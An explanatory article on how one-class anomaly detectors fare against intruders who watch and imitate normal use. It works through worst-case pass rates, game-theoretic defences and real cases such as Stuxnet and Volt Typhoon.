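# Worst-case and average-case error in anomaly detection when an intruder can watch normal use

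## What a one-class detector does and how it errs

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for observations that depart from an established pattern. Banks use it to find suspicious card payments, online services to question logins from unfamiliar devices, and network operators to find traffic that may belong to an attack. A one-class detector is an anomaly detector that learns its rule only from examples of normal use. It then accepts or rejects each new event, which may be a single command, a network connection or a whole working session.

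A one-class detector can reject the legitimate user or accept an intruder. Records of normal use are enough to measure how often it rejects the user, but how often it accepts an intruder depends on what the intruder does. The worst case is an observing intruder, an attacker who has seen legitimate use before acting, knows which events are common, and can imitate them.

### Why the training examples are all normal

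Intrusion detection systems monitor computers and networks for break-ins. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Liu, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into signature-based, anomaly-based and hybrid systems. A signature-based system compares activity with a list of known attack patterns, so it detects known attacks well but new ones badly. An anomaly-based system models normal behaviour and reports departures from it. It needs no description of the attack, but it may raise more false alarms when legitimate behaviour changes over time.

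Examples of attacks are often too scarce to train a detector on both attacks and normal use, as the makers of a spam filter train on both spam and ordinary mail. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that anomalies are often very rare, and most data sets have no labels to show which records are anomalous. Anomalies are also so diverse that little can be learned about the rest from the few on file. Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, give the example of monitoring a machine for faults. Measurements of the healthy machine are easy to collect, but most of the possible faults have never happened, and waiting for them could be expensive or dangerous.

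In security, as Liu and colleagues note, attackers can change their behaviour after observing or probing the detection system. Last year's attacks may then be a poor guide to this year's. A worn bearing, by contrast, fails in the same way whether or not an engineer has learned to recognise the signs.

However, leaving attacks out of the training data gives a detector examples on only one side of the boundary it must draw around normal use. Khan and Madden observe that this makes it hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction. The decision therefore depends on an assumption, usually that normal events are concentrated in a small part of the space of possible events and anomalies are not. Some well-known methods also implicitly treat anomalies as spread evenly over everything that could occur, which Ruff and colleagues describe as a default for someone with no information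 about them. This is a sensible assumption about faults of unknown origin, but a bad one about someone who has spent a week studying the account.

### From audit trails to one-class classifiers

Statisticians were rejecting outliers long before anyone applied the idea to computer security. Its use there goes back to James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultant's report for a client that already kept audit trails, the logs of who used which programs and files and when. Anderson assumed that such logs could yield "normal" ranges for each user's hours, session lengths and choice of data. The main target was the masquerader, someone working under another person's name and password. The computer treats a masquerader as the legitimate user, so only behaviour, such as work at odd hours or an unusual volume of data, can reveal the substitution.

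Anderson also noted that login times don't help detect misuse if a user normally logs in at any hour of any day, and that a legitimate user who abuses authorised access may leave no abnormal pattern in the log. Anderson thought masqueraders were easier to catch, partly because their activity adds to the account owner's and partly because it would disturb the owner's habits. An intruder who has watched the owner can remove much of the second clue by copying those habits.

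Dorothy Denning turned the idea into a general model in 1987. In her model, the system keeps a profile of each user, compares every new log record with that profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies. Many later systems followed this model.

Machine learning researchers came to the problem separately. Khan and Madden trace the term "single-class classification" to a 1975 paper by Minter and "one-class classification" to Moya and colleagues in 1993. Minter's rule accepted an item if it was more likely to belong to the class of interest than to everything else, and applying the rule required knowing, or estimating from past data, how common each item was overall. According to El-Yaniv and Nisenson's *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010), later work did without that knowledge. Tax and Duin's support vector data description (1999) fits the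 smallest sphere that holds nearly all the normal examples and rejects whatever falls outside. The one-class support vector machine of Schölkopf and colleagues (2001) separates the examples from the origin with a plane, and has a setting that caps the share of training examples left on the wrong side. More recent methods have the same aim but use a neural network to choose the features.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson argue that nearly all of this work is an attempt to approximate one strategy, which is to reject the least probable events. Researchers mostly studied the statistical question of how to hold false alarms to a chosen level when the sample of normal use is finite. They gave much less attention to whether the strategy is good against an opponent who knows about it.

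### The two error rates

To answer that question, we need exact definitions. We use those of El-Yaniv and Nisenson, who treat detection as a game between a detector and an adversary. The possible events form a finite list, and x stands for any one of them.

The distribution of normal use, P, gives the probability P(x) that an event from the legitimate user or system is x. The attacking distribution, Q, gives the probability Q(x) that an event from the intruder is x. The rejection rule, r, gives the probability r(x) that the detector rejects event x. A hard rule uses only the values 0 and 1, so it always treats a given event the same way. A randomised rule may use values in between, and so reject an event on some occasions and accept it on others.

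Two sums then describe the detector's performance:

false alarm rate = Σ P(x) · r(x)

pass rate = 1 − Σ Q(x) · r(x)

The false alarm rate is the share of normal events that the detector rejects. The pass rate is the share of the intruder's events that it accepts. Neither rate depends on how often intruders appear.

It is easy to reduce either of these rates to zero by ignoring the other. A detector that accepts everything never raises a false alarm, but it also never stops an intruder. The operator therefore sets a tolerance, δ, which is the highest acceptable false alarm rate, and looks for the rule with the lowest pass rate among those whose false alarm rate is at most δ.

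The false alarm rate is the easier of the two sums to estimate, because it depends on P and the operator has a stock of events drawn from P. The pass rate depends on Q, and Khan and Madden point out that normal data alone gives no information about how many outliers the detector will accept. They conclude that testing requires at least some examples of outliers. Against a deliberate opponent, such examples help only partly, because they reveal the pass rate for whoever produced them and the next intruder may act differently.

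In practice the operator has to estimate P, but El-Yaniv and Nisenson assume that it is known exactly. This assumption favours the defender, so if the best rule still lets an intruder through when P is known, a detector that must learn P from a finite sample cannot be guaranteed to do better.

### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

Intrusion detection and biometrics, the recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, use the same terms for opposite errors. In a bulletin on testing intrusion detection systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2003) defined a false positive as an alert that normal, non-malicious traffic sets off. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a false positive is the incorrect association of two different people, which at a login screen lets an impostor in.

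Both usages are consistent with their own starting point. An intrusion detector looks for attacks, so a "positive" is an alarm. A face recogniser looks for a match, so a "positive" is an acceptance. The one-class literature does not settle the matter, because its authors disagree among themselves:

| What the detector does | Intrusion detection; El-Yaniv and Nisenson | Biometrics; Khan and Madden | Unambiguous name |
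|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a normal event | False positive | False negative | False alarm |
| Accepts an intruder's event | False negative | False positive | Pass |

A "false positive rate of 1%" may mean that the system turns away one legitimate attempt in a hundred, or that it admits one impostor in a hundred. Confusing the two can do harm because the first error is milder. NIST illustrated it with a phone that fails to recognise its owner, who can usually fix the problem by trying again. An admitted impostor has no reason to report the mistake. Many biometric documents avoid the confusion by using the terms "false reject rate" and "false accept rate", which correspond to the false alarm rate and the pass rate.

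### Five events in an office account

Different intruders can have very different pass rates, as a small example shows. Suppose a company monitors an employee's office account and sorts every action into one of five types. Over a long period, 60% of the employee's actions are type A, 25% are type B, and so on down to type E at 1%. The company tolerates false alarms on 5% of normal actions, so δ = 0.05.

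The standard approach is low-density rejection, which rejects the least probable normal events. *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies*, a 2006 conference paper by El-Yaniv and Nisenson, gives a simple recipe for it. The detector adds up the events' probabilities from rarest to most common and rejects each event as long as the running total stays at or below the tolerance δ. Here the total is 0.01 after E and 0.05 after D. Adding C would take it to 0.15, so the detector rejects D and E and accepts the rest.

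| Event | Type of action | P | Rule r | Q: picks uniformly | Q: copies P | Q: always plays A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opening a document or message | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 |
| B | Writing to a colleague | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | Downloading a file | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| D | Sharing a file outside the company | 0.04 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| E | Forwarding all mail to an outside address | 0.01 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |
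| | **Pass rate** | | | **60%** | **95%** | **100%** |

An intruder who picks among the five types at random picks D or E two times in five, and so passes 60% of the time. One who copies the employee's habits, with the same proportions of every action, passes 95% of the time, because when Q equals P the detector rejects the intruder as often as it rejects the employee, which is 5% of the time. An intruder who only opens documents always passes.

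That last intruder does better than a perfect copy of the employee, because the employee sometimes does rare things that set off alarms and the intruder has no need to. El-Yaniv and Nisenson anticipated this, writing that a sophisticated intruder may spy on legitimate use for a while to learn what gains access, and then concentrate on the common events even more heavily than the user does. The intruder doesn't have to know the detector's rule. Watching the employee is enough, because A accounts for 60% of normal use and no hard rule with a tolerance of 5% can reject it.

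### Average case and worst case

An ordinary evaluation produces something like the first of the three percentages. The tester assembles a fixed collection of test attacks, such as random inputs or the recorded behaviour of other users, and calculates the fraction that the detector accepts. This average-case pass rate is a good measurement for one Q, which the tester chose by assembling the collection and whose probabilities match the proportions in it.

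The choice can matter more than the detector does. Suppose the company's software starts to record ten kinds of mail forwarding, each with a tenth of E's probability, instead of the single event E. There are now 14 types of event, and low-density rejection still accepts only A, B and C. An intruder who picks uniformly among them now passes 3 times in 14, or about 21%, down from 60%, even though the detector has not improved. The intruder who copies the employee still passes 95% of the time, and the one who always plays A still passes every time.

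Tests that use other people's data have a similar weakness. Biometric testers commonly compare one person's sample with another person's stored record and count the wrongful matches. These comparisons were long called "impostor trials". *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, repeats a caution from the international vocabulary of biometrics that these trials do not accurately model how a system behaves when there are real impostors. The people in the trials are not trying to resemble anyone. For deliberate attacks such as artefacts and replays, the same rules define a separate acceptance rate for each kind of attack instrument, so that results for several weak kinds do not obscure an effective one.

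The worst-case pass rate replaces the tester's choice of Q with the intruder's. It starts from the attacker's set, which contains all the attacking distributions that the intruder is assumed able to choose from, and takes the highest pass rate that any of them achieves against the rule:

worst-case pass rate = the maximum, over every Q in the attacker's set, of 1 − Σ Q(x) · r(x)

If an average-case test uses a Q from the set, its result cannot exceed this maximum but may be far below it.

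The maximum depends on the set of possible intruder distributions as much as on the detector. If the office intruder can only act at random, the set holds one distribution and the worst case is 60%. Adding the copy of P raises it to 95%, and adding the distribution that always plays A raises it to 100%. An intruder who wants to read confidential documents needs only A, so the company has to plan for a 100% pass rate. An intruder who wants the employee's mail forwarded has to perform E at some point. If at least a fifth of that intruder's actions had to be E, the pass rate could not exceed 80%.

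## Stating what the intruder can see and do

A worst-case pass rate means little unless the assessment states which intruders it covers. The three attacking distributions in the office example were only illustrations. A company assessing a real detector has to derive its attacker's set from assumptions about what the intruder knows, which events the intruder can produce, and what the attack has to achieve. It helps to keep these assumptions separate, because someone may know exactly how an employee types but be unable to type that way, and a thief with full control of an account may not know how its owner normally uses it.

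### What the intruder may know

El-Yaniv and Nisenson let the adversary choose Q using any knowledge of P, of the rule r, or of both. In practice an intruder may have some of this knowledge and lack the rest:

| Knowledge | Where it might come from | What it allows in the office account |
|---|---|---|
| The common events | Watching a few of the employee's actions | Keeping to A |
| All of P | Long observation, or a copy of the logs | Matching the employee's proportions, rare actions included |
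| The type of rule | Documentation, or the same product elsewhere | Working out that the detector rejects the rarest events |
| The threshold | The detector's settings | Telling whether C is safe |
| Individual decisions | Trying an action and seeing the result | Testing C directly, at the risk of an alarm |

How useful each item is depends on the intruder's purpose. At a tolerance of 5%, the detector accepts C, downloading a file. At 15% it would reject C, because E, D and C together make up exactly 15% of normal use. An intruder who wants files therefore gains from knowing the threshold, but one who only wants to read documents can ignore it, because the detector accepts A at both tolerances.

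The detector's individual decisions are often the hardest thing for an intruder to see. A login screen shows the result, but many monitoring systems send their alarms only to an analyst. If the rule is randomised, a single decision also reveals little. One accepted download, for example, shows only that the detector does not always reject C.

### Why the analysis assumes that the workings are known

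Security engineers generally assume that an opponent knows how a system works, and try to make it secure anyway. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. Anything that has to stay secret should be small and easy to replace, like a key.

In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) apply the same reasoning to detectors that monitor the requests a program makes to the operating system. They assume that the attacker knows how the detector works, because its source code will be very hard to keep secret once many sites have installed it. They also assume that the attacker knows most of what the detector counts as normal. System software behaves much the same on machines with the same version and configuration, so an attacker can study several similar machines and keep only the behaviour common to all of them. This list is incomplete, but the attacker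 needs only some of the accepted behaviour.

This shortcut probably works less well against a detector that models a person, since two employees differ more than two copies of the same mail server. The intruder may have to watch the actual employee. But habits make a poor secret, because an employee whose habits have leaked can't replace them like a password.

Secrecy can still slow an intruder down, but El-Yaniv and Nisenson point out that limiting what the intruder knows about P, the rule or the tolerance does not improve the best pass rate the defender can guarantee. A guarantee has to cover every distribution in the attacker's set, and an uninformed intruder may happen to use the worst one. For example, an intruder who has never heard of the detector and has broken in to read documents will open them all day, playing A every time. To lower the guaranteed pass rate, the defender needs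 a justified limit on what the intruder can do.

This assumption makes the worst-case figure too pessimistic for careless intruders. A company that expects many of them can calculate a second figure for that group, as long as it doesn't present that figure as the worst case.

### What the intruder can produce and must achieve

The intruder's credentials, equipment, location and body limit the events the intruder can produce. Stating assumptions about what the intruder can do lets others dispute them. Wagner and Soto, for instance, assume that the attacker can take control of a program without the detector noticing, and they acknowledge that this is not always true.

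Assumed limits on what an intruder can do can also go out of date. NCSC's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued with agencies from nine other countries, describes large networks of hijacked home and small-office routers through which China-linked groups send their traffic. The traffic usually leaves the network from a device in the target's own region, so a company that expects foreign intruders to connect from unfamiliar countries might wrongly leave local connections out of the attacker's set. The advisory is evidence that these groups can produce such connections, but it doesn't say that they record the target's connections first.

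The aim of the attack narrows the set further, because some events are useless to the intruder and others are indispensable. Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, build the aim into their model of the game. The attacker sees the detector's rule, chooses an action, and receives a reward that depends on the action, but only if the detector misses it. The expected gain is therefore

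expected gain = reward × probability of escaping detection

The defender looks for the rule that minimises the attacker's highest expected gain while keeping false alarms within a fixed limit.

In their model, the defender may also never see the intruder's action by itself. In their example, an intruder wants to copy a 100 MB file out of a computer through the user's Dropbox folder, and the detector checks only the total uploaded each hour. If the user and the intruder both upload in the same hour, the detector measures only their combined total.

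Suppose, for example, that the user uploads nothing in nine hours out of ten and 40 MB in the tenth, and that the detector flags any hourly total above 50 MB. An intruder who sends 50 MB in an hour escapes detection nine times in ten, for an expected gain of 45 MB. One who sends 10 MB always escapes, but gains only 10 MB. To weigh these options, the intruder has to know how often the user uploads as well as how much. Using real records of DNS queries, the look-ups that turn website names into network addresses, Petrova and colleagues found that an informed attacker could smuggle 50% more data past the best conventional detector than past theirs.

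A full statement for the office account might run as follows. The intruder has the employee's password, has watched the account for a week, and knows both the rule and its threshold. The intruder can perform every action except E, forwarding all mail, which requires a colleague's approval. The intruder wants files, and at least three in ten of the intruder's actions must be downloads. In symbols:

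attacker's set = every distribution Q with Q(E) = 0 and Q(C) ≥ 0.3

This set excludes an intruder who always plays A, because that intruder never gets a file. It also excludes an exact copy of the employee, because the copy downloads too rarely and occasionally plays E. It includes an intruder who opens documents 70% of the time and downloads files 30% of the time. A reviewer who doubts the result can now ask whether the approval step works, or whether a patient intruder could succeed with one download in ten.

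If the aim is stated as a share of actions, the intruder can appear to succeed even when the attack fails. Suppose forwarding is possible after all and the intruder needs to do it just once. By adding 99 harmless document openings, the intruder can reach a pass rate of 99% even though the detector rejects the forwarding. When an attack depends on a particular event, the statement should name that event, and the company should work out separately how often the detector accepts it.

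### Why an intruder who has watched prefers common events

In section 5 of their 2010 paper, El-Yaniv and Nisenson base their warning about spying intruders on an authentication system in which every attempt leads either to access or to an alarm. Because a failed attempt raises an alarm, an intruder who has seen which events are common has a strong reason to stick to them, even more closely than the user does, unless the attack requires a rarer one.

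This changes what the defender can infer from a rare event such as E. If the intruder picks uniformly among the five types, E is good evidence of an intrusion, because the intruder produces it 20 times as often as the employee does. But an intruder who always plays A never produces E, so seeing it proves that the employee is at the keyboard.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson argue from incentives and offer no data on how real intruders behave. Their argument also requires that the common events serve the intruder's purpose and that the detector judges each event separately. A detector that considered events together might flag a hundred document openings in a row with no messages sent.

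### How little watching is enough

If an event has probability p, an observer who sees n independent events will see it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance of missing it every time. For A, four observations give 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. For B, eleven give about 96%. The full list for the office account is:

| Event | P | Observations needed for at least a 95% chance of seeing it |
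|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 4 |
| B | 0.25 | 11 |
| C | 0.10 | 29 |
| D | 0.04 | 74 |
| E | 0.01 | 299 |

To be fairly sure of seeing a rare action that has probability p, an observer needs to watch about 3/p actions. If the employee performs 100 actions a day, the observer will probably see action A within minutes but may need three days to see action E.

The employee produces accepted events 95% of the time, so a single action that the intruder observes has a 95% chance of being one the detector accepts. This holds however many types of event there are, so describing behaviour in more detail doesn't by itself protect against an intruder who can reproduce what they saw. The intruder may not need to know that A is the most common event, which takes somewhat longer to learn. After 20 observations, there is about a 95% chance that A has occurred more often than every other type.

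Real actions are not independent. An employee may spend the morning on documents and the afternoon on messages, so an observer learns less from 20 consecutive actions than from 20 actions on different days. But an intruder who obtains old logs can collect hundreds of observations at once.

Estimation is harder for the defender than for the intruder. Low-density rejection requires finding the least probable events and adding up their probabilities, which takes far more data than identifying the most probable ones. To estimate a probability to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence, the company needs about 64 recorded actions for A and about 9,500 for E. The combined probability of D and E exactly equals the 5% tolerance, so if the company overestimates it even slightly, the recipe will reject only E and start accepting D. The recipe accepts A either way, so this error doesn't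 affect an intruder who keeps to A.

### Intrusions that drew on normal activity

Intruders often work through real accounts and ordinary tools. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatsDay Bulletin* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike classed 82% of the attacks in its latest annual report as free of malware. CrowdStrike also reported that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system to another. In that time an observer of the office account would see about six actions, enough to reveal A with a probability above 99%. But the 82% figure covers anyone who used a stolen password, and most of those intruders may never have studied the password's owner, so individual cases are better evidence that intruders watch normal use.

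The clearest example is Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that one of its two attacks raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Before doing so, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, which it then replayed in a loop to the operators' screens and to any software alarms. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found, in the Symantec report *Stuxnet 0.5*, that the program first waited for the plant to settle into steady operation, which could take about 30 days, so the recording came from a calm period. Centrifuges at Natanz broke down regularly, so the replayed values were probably steadier than the real ones would have been, much as El-Yaniv and Nisenson's intruder is more regular than the user.

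Langner says Stuxnet did not use the replay in its later attack on the centrifuges' speed, though many accounts say it did. That attack suspended the normal control program, and any display that relied on the controller would have kept showing the last speed. Since the speed was normally constant, a frozen reading looked right. How much damage either attack did is still unclear.

Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, blended its activity with that of a network's staff by "living off the land". The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land to Evade Detection* describes this as using a system's built-in administration tools to avoid standing out from normal activity. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and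 Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, says that the group studied typical user behaviour at its targets before breaking in. Once inside, it extracted security logs for particular users and periods.

The advisory suggests that in some cases the group may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so as not to set off alerts, though this motive is the agencies' inference. They state more firmly that after gaining access to legitimate accounts, the group did very little apart from further reconnaissance, and they report signs that it had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. CISA does not say how many of the victims had an anomaly detector running, so those five years do not give a measured pass rate.

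A more recent case is BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder continuing access to a machine). Google Cloud reports that the intruders often made its name, and even its functions, resemble those of legitimate software on the machine. They also watched the defenders. At one organisation, they installed a copy after the investigation of the break-in had begun and set it to stay silent until a date months away.

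Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* reports that some BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days. A detector trained on such logs could learn what normal use looks like entirely from activity recorded after the intruder got in.

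## Computing the intruder's best pass rate

Once a company has written down the attacker's set, finding the lowest pass rate it can guarantee is a problem in game theory. Game theorists have studied similar contests since they began analysing arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection in general as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. In these games an opponent chooses the alternative to normal behaviour, which an ordinary statistical test takes as given.

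### The game between detector and adversary

In the game that El-Yaniv and Nisenson set out, the detector moves first and chooses a rule r whose false alarm rate is at most δ. The adversary, who may know r, then chooses Q from the attacker's set. The detector's payoff is the rejection rate, Σ Q(x) · r(x). The game is zero-sum, which means that whatever one side gains the other loses. The detector is looking for

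best guaranteed rejection rate = max over permitted r of [ min over Q in the attacker's set of Σ Q(x) · r(x) ]

The inner part finds the attacking distribution that a given rule rejects least often. The outer part picks the rule for which that lowest rejection rate is highest. Subtracting that rate from 1 gives the lowest worst-case pass rate any permitted rule can achieve.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson compare the problem to an investment. The detector has a budget of δ. Each event x is an asset that costs P(x), and r(x) is the fraction of it that the detector buys. The adversary then sets Q(x), the price at which the detector sells. If the adversary had to set the selling prices first, the detector would buy the assets with the highest return, Q(x)/P(x), until the money ran out. Because the detector has to buy first, it needs a purchase that pays reasonably well whatever prices the adversary sets.

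In the office account, the budget is just enough to reject D and E every time. Rejecting A every time would require twelve times that budget.

### Why the share of hostile traffic does not matter

It may seem that a company under constant attack needs a different rule from one that sees an intruder once a decade. Let h be the share of all events that come from intruders. The detector's overall error is then

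overall error = (1 − h) · false alarm rate + h · pass rate

A randomised rule with tolerance left over can reject more without raising the pass rate, so the detector may as well use the whole tolerance. El-Yaniv and Nisenson point out that this fixes the first term at (1 − h) · δ. Only the pass rate remains to be minimised, and multiplying it by h doesn't change which rule makes it smallest. Two companies with the same P, tolerance and attacker's set should therefore use the same rule, even if one has a thousand times as many intruders.

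The hostile share does matter when the company chooses δ, because a company with many intruders may accept more false alarms. If it wants to minimise a weighted sum of the two errors, it can solve the game for a range of δ values and keep the one that gives the lowest sum.

### An intruder who can do anything

Suppose first that the intruder's set contains every possible distribution. Let m be the lowest rejection probability r(x) that the rule gives to any event x. The intruder can produce that event every time, for a pass rate of 1 − m. No other distribution does better, because its rejection rate is an average of the values r(x), none of which is below m. The false alarm rate is also an average of these values, so m cannot be higher than δ.

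Any usable hard rule accepts at least one event, because a rule that rejected everything would have a false alarm rate of 100%. So m is 0, and the worst-case pass rate is 100% however carefully the company draws the boundary.

A randomised rule can do slightly better. The best one gives every event that occurs in normal use the same probability, δ, of being rejected, so the intruder gains nothing by choosing one of these events over another. It can always reject events that never occur in normal use without causing false alarms. The intruder's pass rate is then 1 − δ, or 95% in the office account.

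El-Yaniv and Nisenson compare this rule to tossing a biased coin, and they call the result practically worthless. The employee and the intruder each set off the alarm 5% of the time, so an alarm is no evidence of an intrusion. If one action in a thousand is hostile, one alarm in a thousand is real, and an analyst would do just as well picking actions from the log at random.

An intruder can pass at least 95% of the time whenever the attacker's set contains P, because any permitted rule rejects an exact copy of the employee at most 5% of the time. Against the best randomised rule, an intruder with unlimited freedom passes no more often than one who can only copy the employee.

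Assuming that the copy is slightly wrong doesn't help much either. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) studied detectors that give each input a score and reject it if the score is too low. They proved that, under a mild condition, for every such score there is a distribution other than P that the detector rejects no more often than normal inputs. For instance, suppose the employee uses ten kinds of mail forwarding equally often. An intruder copies the employee's proportions, except that every forwarding is of the first kind. The intruder's distribution Q differs from P, but a detector that scores each event by its probability in normal use gives both people the same mix of scores.

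### An intruder with a limited choice of events

El-Yaniv and Nisenson restrict the adversary by requiring a minimum distance between Q and P. The purpose of an attack suggests another restriction. Call the set of events that are of use to the intruder S, and suppose that the intruder can mix them in any proportions. Write P(S) for the share of normal use that they make up. A short calculation, which extends the published analysis, gives

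best guaranteed rejection rate = the smaller of 1 and δ / P(S)

The proof takes two lines:

1. If the intruder copies the employee's proportions within S, so that Q(x) = P(x)/P(S), the rejection rate is the average of r over S. This equals Σ P(x) · r(x) / P(S), summed over S, and cannot exceed δ/P(S) because the sum is at most δ.
2. If the detector rejects every event in S with probability δ/P(S), or 1 if that is smaller, and accepts everything else, its false alarm rate is at most δ and it rejects every Q on S at exactly that rate.

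Rejecting all of S gives a false-alarm rate of P(S), so a detector that tolerates a rate of δ can reject the fraction δ/P(S) of S. El-Yaniv and Nisenson mention the special case in which the adversary always plays the most common event. A detector whose tolerance exceeds that event's probability could then block the adversary completely.

The first line also shows why keeping the rule secret doesn't improve the guarantee. If the intruder copies the employee's behavior within S, every permitted rule rejects with probability at most δ/P(S), whether or not the intruder knows the rule. Revealing the rejection probabilities doesn't weaken the guarantee either, as long as the intruder can't predict the individual coin tosses.

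For the office account, with δ = 0.05, the results are:

| Events the intruder can use (S) | P(S) | Best guaranteed rejection rate | Pass rate, best randomised rule | Pass rate, best hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.00 | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| A and B | 0.85 | 5.9% | 94.1% | 100% |
| A | 0.60 | 8.3% | 91.7% | 100% |
| C, D and E | 0.15 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| C | 0.10 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
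| D and E | 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A hard rule stops the intruder completely if it is allowed to reject every event in S. Otherwise, it must accept at least one event in S, and the intruder uses an accepted event.

An alarm is also better evidence when S is rare. If the rule raises false alarms only on S, an alarm multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 1/P(S), which is 20 for D and E but only 1.7 for A. The coin toss doesn't affect this factor, which arises because all the intruder's actions fall in S but only a fraction P(S) of the employee's do. Even with a factor of 20, only about one alarm in 50 is real if one action in a thousand is hostile.

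These guarantees hold only if the company is right about S. The best rule against an intruder who needs A rejects 8.3% of document openings and accepts everything else, including forwarding all mail to an outside address. If the intruder wants the mail instead, the pass rate is 100%. The company can hedge by treating A, D and E as the usable events, but together they make up 65% of normal use, so the guaranteed rejection rate falls to 7.7%. Including A keeps this rate low because rejecting A 1% of the time uses as much of the tolerance as rejecting both D and E 12% of the time.

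### Attacks that need only some rare events

Most intruders can surround the events they need with harmless ones. The intruder described earlier, who wants files, cannot perform E, and at least three in ten of their actions must be downloads. Their actions are otherwise unrestricted. The δ/P(S) formula doesn't apply directly to this intruder because the requirement covers only part of what they do.

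The company can still find the answer by checking a few extreme cases. For a fixed rule, the rejection rate is a weighted average, so the intruder's best choice always lies at a corner of the attacker's set. This set has four corners: one where the intruder only downloads, and three where the intruder downloads 30% of the time and spends the other 70% entirely on A, B or D. The company needs the rule whose lowest rejection rate over the four corners is highest. Finding it is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that ordinary software can solve. The same method works for any attacker's set defined by a finite list of such requirements.

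The solution uses the whole tolerance on C, rejecting half of all downloads. The intruder's rejection rate is then at least 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%, so the pass rate is at most 85%. A hard rule cannot reject C without exceeding the tolerance, so the intruder passes every time.

If the intruder is patient enough to download in only one action out of ten, the best guaranteed rejection rate drops to about 5%, hardly better than the coin. The employee also downloads one time in ten, so the requirement no longer forces the intruder to behave differently. The company had some protection before because the intruder needed downloads more often than the employee did.

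### Where the protection comes from

P(S) and the intruder's need for a rare event don't depend on the detector, so a better model of normal use can help the company reach the guaranteed rate but cannot raise it. To raise it, the company has to accept more false alarms or arrange its work so that the events an intruder needs become rarer in normal use. Halving P(S) helps as much as doubling the tolerance for false alarms. If the company moved half of its routine downloads to an automatic process that the detector doesn't have to judge, C would fall from 10% to 5% of the employee's actions, and the guaranteed rejection rate for an intruder who only downloads would rise from 50% to 100%.

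In the ideal case, the employee never does what the intruder needs to do, so P(S) is zero and the detector can reject all of S without false alarms. The detector still has to learn the boundary of normal use from a finite sample. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that this is possible under further assumptions, for example that normal inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains no abnormal inputs.

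An attack's purpose can limit it in the same way when behaviour is continuous. *Covert Vehicle Misguidance and Its Detection* (Tanaka, Sawada and colleagues, 2024) starts from a field experiment in which researchers used false GPS signals to lead a 65-metre yacht off course. Such an attack can look like the effect of wind and currents. In the paper's model, the vessel drifts at random around its planned course, and the attacker adds a push that must bring it into an unsafe region with at least a set probability. The detector receives the whole path and has a cap on its false alarms.

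If the attacker must plan the push in advance, without reacting to the vessel's position, the best plan is provably a constant push just strong enough to meet the requirement. The best test uses only how far off course the vessel ends up. If the cap on false alarms is 5% and the attack must succeed 95% of the time, the attack escapes detection exactly as often as drift alone would carry the vessel into the unsafe region. An attacker who wants an outcome that drift produces 16% of the time therefore escapes 16% of the time, and the rate falls to 2.3% for an outcome that drift produces 2.3% of the time.

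### When the intruder wants more than to pass

The zero-sum game counts every accepted event as an equal gain for the intruder. A real intruder may value a download far more than a glance at the calendar, or may fear being caught. The worst-case pass rate is still an upper limit on how often such an intruder passes, because it covers every distribution in the attacker's set, whatever the intruder's motive. But the rule that minimises the worst-case pass rate may not minimise the damage.

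*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows that the zero-sum solution still applies if the defender's loss is always the same multiple of the attacker's gain. If that ratio varies, the solution may not apply. The cost of mounting an attack can also make the game nonzero-sum. In *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019) keep the cap on false alarms but subtract from the attacker's pass rate a cost that depends on Q. An intruder might then prefer a crude attack to a perfect imitation that takes a month of watching.

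*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models an intruder who collects a reward for each attack and receives a fixed penalty if detected. The defender weighs false alarms against detections rather than setting a fixed tolerance. The best defence is random and rejects high-reward events more often, by just enough for the higher expected penalty to offset the extra reward. If a download is worth 20 more to the intruder than reading a document, and the penalty for detection is 100, the detector rejects downloads 20 percentage points more often, provided that the intruder uses both.

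The attacker, meanwhile, imitates normal use, but mostly on the events that pay best. For any event that the defender sometimes rejects and sometimes accepts, the two choices must be equally good for the defender, so

h · Q(x) · benefit of a detection = (1 − h) · P(x) · cost of a false alarm

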